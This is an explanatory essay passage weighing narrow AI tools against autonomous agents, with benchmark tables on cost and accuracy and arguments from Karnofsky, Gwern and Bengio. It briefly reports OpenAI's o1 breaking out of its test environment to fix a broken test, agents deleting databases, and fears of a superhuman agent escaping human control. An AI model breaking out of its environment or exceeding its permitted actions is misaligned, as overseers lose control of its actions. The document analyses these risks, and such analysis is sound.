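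Almost every system in this section relies on a stand-in of this kind. Bail tools predict arrests instead of crimes, and child-protection tools predict placement in foster care instead of abuse. Companies train feeds on clicks and viewing time, which they can record within seconds, but they may never find out about lost sleep or regret. The Swedish trial avoided the problem by following the women for up to two years after screening and counting the cancers that the software and the radiologists had missed.

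## Do narrower tools deliver more value for the risk than agents?

Narrower tools usually do better than agents when a task is one decision repeated many times and past cases with known right answers are available. On such tasks they often match or beat large language models at a small fraction of the cost. When the work varies from case to case, a narrow tool may be impossible or too expensive to build, and agents become more competitive as their models improve. None of the head-to-head tests measures value per unit of risk, so the general claim that narrower tools deliver more value for the risk is still based more on argument than on measurement.

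### The argument for narrower tools

Different people hold different parts of the argument, which comes to four premises and a conclusion:

Premise 1: Narrow tools have proven their value.

Premise 2: Their errors are bounded, and an operator can measure them in advance.

Premise 3: A person stands between the tool's output and any action.

Premise 4: Letting the system act alone adds little value.

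Conclusion: For most purposes, a narrower tool gives more value for the risk.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) gives practical support for the premises about value and measurable errors. A company that trains its own small classifier can freeze a version, reproduce an old decision and revert to an earlier model if a new one does worse. The classifier also outputs a probability for every category, so the company can set a threshold. A rented language model may change when the provider updates it, and it often returns a label without a usable probability. The classifier's errors are "bounded" only in the sense that it can do nothing worse than pick a wrong category, and the Dutch benefits scandal showed how much harm an institution can do with wrong categories.

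The premise that autonomy adds little comes partly from practitioners. In 2024, Anthropic recommended starting with the simplest thing that works and said that a single model call with relevant documents and examples in the prompt is usually enough for many applications. This doesn't establish how often a more complex system is worth using.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face defend human control more strongly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses a branch of the program, then a tool and its inputs, then whether to keep going. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They examined how 14 values are affected as systems move up the scale, and found that risks to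 safety, privacy and security grow, while efficiency and help for users can improve. They judged that systems under some human control have the better balance of benefits and risks, and found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

Their evidence comes from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news, and it doesn't quantify the benefits or the risks. Which agents they object to also depends on what counts as full autonomy, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents write and run new code all the time, and they have the best record of any agents so far. If a sandbox is enough to keep them within constraints, the objection doesn't apply to them or to most commercial agents.

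Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by comparing warning systems. The case shows how valuable it can be to have a person check a tool's output before anyone acts on it. But the computers only raised an alarm, so it also shows that a narrow tool can make a nearly catastrophic error.

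### The safety version

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different argument in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the passage. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the choice and the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but the tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so even a very capable AI could run as a tool.

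*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system along these lines called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would pursue no goals in the world. It could also guard an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people. In that role, it would act as a classifier within a system that includes an agent.

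Bengio and colleagues worry about a superhuman agent escaping human control. Nobody knows how likely that is, so they appeal to the precautionary principle rather than calculate expected value. Their argument doesn't depend on the premises about proven value or small gains from autonomy, so results from breast screening or customer service do little to support or weaken it.

### The case for agents

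The best-known case against confining AI to the role of a tool is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. One of its arguments is that human review limits speed. If review takes up a share h of a process's time, making everything else instant speeds up the process by at most a factor of 1/h. When review takes half the time, for example, the process can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI is. Competitors who remove the reviewer escape this limit, so Gwern expects markets and armies to prefer agents.

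Gwern also doubts that the human reviewer adds much safety. In computer-assisted chess matches, players at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games. Claude Code's testers were also weak reviewers, missing most of the dangerous commands. Human review reduces risk only if the reviewer can still spot bad outputs.

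Gwern also claims that agents will become more capable than tools, because choosing what to try and seeing the result is a better way to learn. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to just give an answer.

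The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, as Gwern acknowledges. Real agents often haven't learned this. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the free agent could have answered immediately on every task, yet on seven of the 19 tasks it did worse than the same model's single answer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler made the opposite economic forecast, that narrow AI services would win despite the advantages of agency.

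Karnofsky's separation of calculation and action may also be hard to maintain. Google Maps only suggests routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, the tool is one of the resources available, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

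A more practical objection is that much of the work people want done, such as fixing a bug or producing an architect's drawing, requires more than a classifier. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on the same tasks. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.6% less time. The saving of about $22 per task is substantial, but it disappears if checking the result takes more than $22 worth of someone's time.

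Each narrow tool also has to be built. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, write that a model predicting patients' outcomes typically needs data on hundreds or thousands of patients, which makes rare diseases difficult. They investigated whether language models could make such predictions with data on a few dozen patients. The need for so much data is an argument for general models, but not for agents, because a language model that predicts an outcome makes one decision and takes no action.

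Agents may reduce the cost of building narrow tools by writing them. Chen and Liang (2026), in *SAGE*, had three agents diagnose a dataset and tune a fraud-detection model for it. Their system won 96% of comparisons with other methods on five datasets. Kumar and colleagues had a strong model replace individual steps of their hand-built workflows with ordinary code. The code could decline to answer and return the case to a language model, and the researchers kept it only if it rarely gave wrong answers on held-out test cases. At least one step passed in seven of 13 workflows. An agent that works this way makes its mistakes before anyone relies on the tool, so the builder can discard a bad version.

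Agents are also improving quickly, as METR's time horizons show, and a better model can reverse a comparison. *OOPMAS* (2026) compares a system that writes new agents and a new workflow for every question with one that finds a good workflow in advance and reuses it. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the reused workflow scored 65.4% and the new workflows 51.0%. With GPT-5.2, the system that wrote a new workflow each time was ahead by about 27 points. The researchers were testing their own method, which may have biased the results in its favour, but the reversal helps explain why results from weaker models favour fixed workflows.

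### Comparing unlike things

Narrow tools have had much longer than agents to prove their value. Companies have been improving recommender systems and fraud classifiers for decades, while agents that can finish a day's work are very new. Some classifiers had poor early versions too, such as Epic's first sepsis model, and agents are improving so fast that an assessment from late 2025 would already be badly out of date.

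Failed classifiers also tend to go unreported. A bank that trains a model, finds it no better than its old rules and drops it has little reason to publish the result. The tools that people cite as proof, such as AI in breast screening, are the ones that survived. An agent that deletes a database, by contrast, is in the news within days. The comparison therefore sets the best narrow tools against a sample of agents that includes conspicuous failures. Without a count of the abandoned classifiers, nobody can say what share of all classifiers deliver value.

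Value and risk have no common unit across these systems. A screening programme counts cancers, Netflix counts hours watched and a software company counts merged changes. Even in money, "more value for the risk" can mean earning more per dollar of expected loss or earning more after subtracting that loss. Suppose a narrow tool earns $100 a day with an expected loss of $1, and an agent earns $10,000 with an expected loss of $1,000. The tool earns ten times as much per dollar of expected loss, but the agent earns $9,000 a day after losses, against the tool's $99. Someone who can absorb the loss should prefer the agent, unless the loss falls on other people who had no say.

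Harm from a recommender feed is also spread across many users, while harm from an agent usually arrives all at once. If a feed did $1 of harm a year to each of 100 million users, the total would equal a hundred losses of $1 million. Nobody would report it as an incident, and no single user could prove it. People who judge risk by incidents will therefore overestimate how safe feeds are compared with agents.

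### A narrow domain or few steps

"Narrow" can mean a limited domain or a small number of steps, and a system can have either without the other.

| | Few steps | Many linked steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited domain** | A classifier that reads breast X-rays | A Waymo car |
| **Broad domain** | A chatbot that answers one question on any subject | An agent with access to a company's systems |

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver. They only drive, and only in areas the company has prepared. But each trip takes thousands of linked decisions, and a wrong one can be fatal. The passenger chooses a destination, and no person approves each turn. By the company's own figures, the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

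Waymo's cars are not language-model agents, but they show that a long chain of actions does not by itself make a system unreliable. A car receives new sensor data many times a second, so it can correct small errors before they build up. Because every trip is the same kind of task, Waymo can also count crashes per million miles and compare that rate with human drivers'. This benefit of a limited domain is separate from the benefit of having few steps, which is that errors have less room to compound.

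Bengio and colleagues also treat these limits separately. They suggest restricting an AI's knowledge to one field, restricting what its actions can affect, or restricting how far ahead it can plan. An employer could combine them differently for each job, for instance by letting an agent take hundreds of steps in a single database that it can read but not change.

### Tests on the same task

The fairest evidence comes from testing both kinds of system on the same work. Valdes Gonzalez compared small classifiers, trained on labelled examples, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard sets of texts. The table shows the cost per million texts and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) with recall (the share of real cases the system finds). The last two language-model costs are calculated from the study's token counts and prices.

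| Task | Best small classifier | Its cost | Best language model | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.8% | $33 | 96.5% | $2,120 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 94.4% | $8 | 94.4% | $600 |
| News stories, four topics | 94.6% | $10 | 91.4% | about $440 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 99.4% | $7 | 98.8% | about $750 |

The classifiers tied or won on three of the four tasks, and the language models cost 44 to 107 times as much. But on film reviews, the language model made about 16,400 fewer errors per million texts for an extra $2,087, which would be worth paying if each wrong label cost more than about 13 cents. These costs exclude training. The classifiers were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples, while the language models were given a few or none. Newer language models would probably score higher.

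Valdes Gonzalez also ranked the models by F1 divided by cost, with a penalty for slow answers. This ranking is a poor guide to risk, because random guessing would beat every model in the study. Guessing scores about 50% on a balanced choice between two labels and costs almost nothing.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional script with an agent for fetching mammogram and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. Each was run twice on the same 69 patients, a week apart.

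| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports fetched, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents fetched | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, so it was also less predictable. But it ran on a small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The website's layout also never changed, so the test didn't measure an agent's main advantage over a script, which is that it may still work when a page changes.

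Language models did better in fraud detection. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared a language-model system with CatBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, which they retrained periodically. The test covered 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system found 8.1 percentage points more of the frauds at about the same precision, but its 3.8-point lead in F1 was not statistically significant. It blocked 6.1% of payments, compared with 5.0% for the classifier, and took about 1.5 seconds per payment, compared with less than a tenth of a second.

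The language model was most useful against a new kind of attack. In one week with a burst of 206 similar frauds, the system's detection rate for them was 42 percentage points higher than the original classifier's, while retraining the classifier raised its rate by only nine points. The language model had access to each user's recent payments and could detect a change in behaviour. When it was given only the current payment, its detection rate across all frauds was 22 points lower than the original classifier's.

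Tan and colleagues call their system an agent, but it makes one model call per payment, so it is closer to a classifier built from a language model. Every week, another model reviews confirmed errors and proposes new rules. An ordinary program accepts only the rules that past data support, and these can change only borderline decisions. When the researchers let the model keep its lessons as free text instead, it blocked 14.8% of payments with Sonnet 4.6 and 41.4% with GPT-5.4. Much of the system's value therefore came from limiting what the language model could change.

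Older or smaller language models did worse than conventional classifiers at predictions from tables of data. AlMarri et al. (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, found that a conventional classifier predicted loan repayment with an AUC of 0.73, against 0.67 for the best of three small open models. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* examined predictions of death in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage and found that the language models' outputs varied substantially with the wording of the prompt, which is a serious fault in a risk score.

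*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compared a single model call with an agent for matching passages of classical texts to their translations. The agent cost 1.8 times as much, but its results were more reliably structured and had fewer defects. Adding an audit of the agent's work raised the cost to 5.2 times that of a single call, with no statistically established benefit. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), agents passed more checkpoints on 12 financial tasks, at a similar cost, when their instructions specified file locations and formats than when the instructions were brief and vague. More specific instructions can therefore help an agent without replacing it with a narrower tool.

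None of these tests measures value per unit of risk. Most count every error equally, and none records irreversible losses. Tan and colleagues came closest by also weighting each fraud by its amount. On that measure, the share of the money at stake that their system protected was 7.8 points higher than the retrained classifier's. But the measure leaves out the harm to honest customers whose payments the system blocked. A proper test would run a narrow tool and an agent on the same live work, record the value of each result and the harm each error did to everyone affected, and continue long enough to catch rare losses.

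### Which tasks suit which system

Four features of a task say more about the right choice than the label "agent" or "classifier" does.

| Feature | Favours a narrower tool | Favours an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Errors have lasting effects | Someone can undo an error cheaply |
| Checkability | Past cases show the right answers, but nobody can check each new result in time | A test or a person can check each result cheaply |
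| Volume | Millions of similar decisions | A few jobs, or one |
| Variety | The same inputs and possible answers every time | Each case needs different steps |

Whether an error can be undone depends more on how the output is used than on the kind of model. A classifier that automatically cuts off a family's benefits is more dangerous than an agent editing a copy of a file. When errors are permanent, the advantage of a narrower tool is that a person can review one decision more easily than a long series of agent actions.

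To check a classifier, its operator needs a record of past answers, whereas an agent benefits most from a check on the current task. Anthropic expected agents to add most value on tasks that combine conversation with action, have clear success criteria, provide feedback and include human oversight. It gave coding and customer support as examples, and noted that some support companies charge only for cases their agents resolve. This pricing works only if both the company and its customer can tell when a case is resolved.

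Volume decides whether a narrow tool repays the cost of building it:

break-even volume = extra building cost / saving per case

On short phrases, where the classifier and the language model scored the same, the classifier saved $592 per million texts. If labelling the training examples cost $10,000, the company would recover that after about 17 million texts. The script saved 15.7 cents per laboratory report. If it cost $400 more to build than the agent, it would pay for itself after about 2,500 reports, provided the website did not change in the meantime.

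A narrow tool takes more work when cases vary, because each new kind of case needs more training data or another branch in the program. Variety also makes errors harder to measure, since last year's cases may not resemble next year's. The burst of fraud at Coinbase was a small example, and the language model handled it better because it did not depend on having seen that attack before.

Many jobs have features from each column, and an employer can divide them accordingly. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) sorted survey answers into topics with a small classifier and sent only those below 50% confidence to GPT-3.5, an old language model. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. Similarly, a refund desk could have an agent talk to the customer and collect the facts, then have a fixed rule or a person decide whether to issue the refund.
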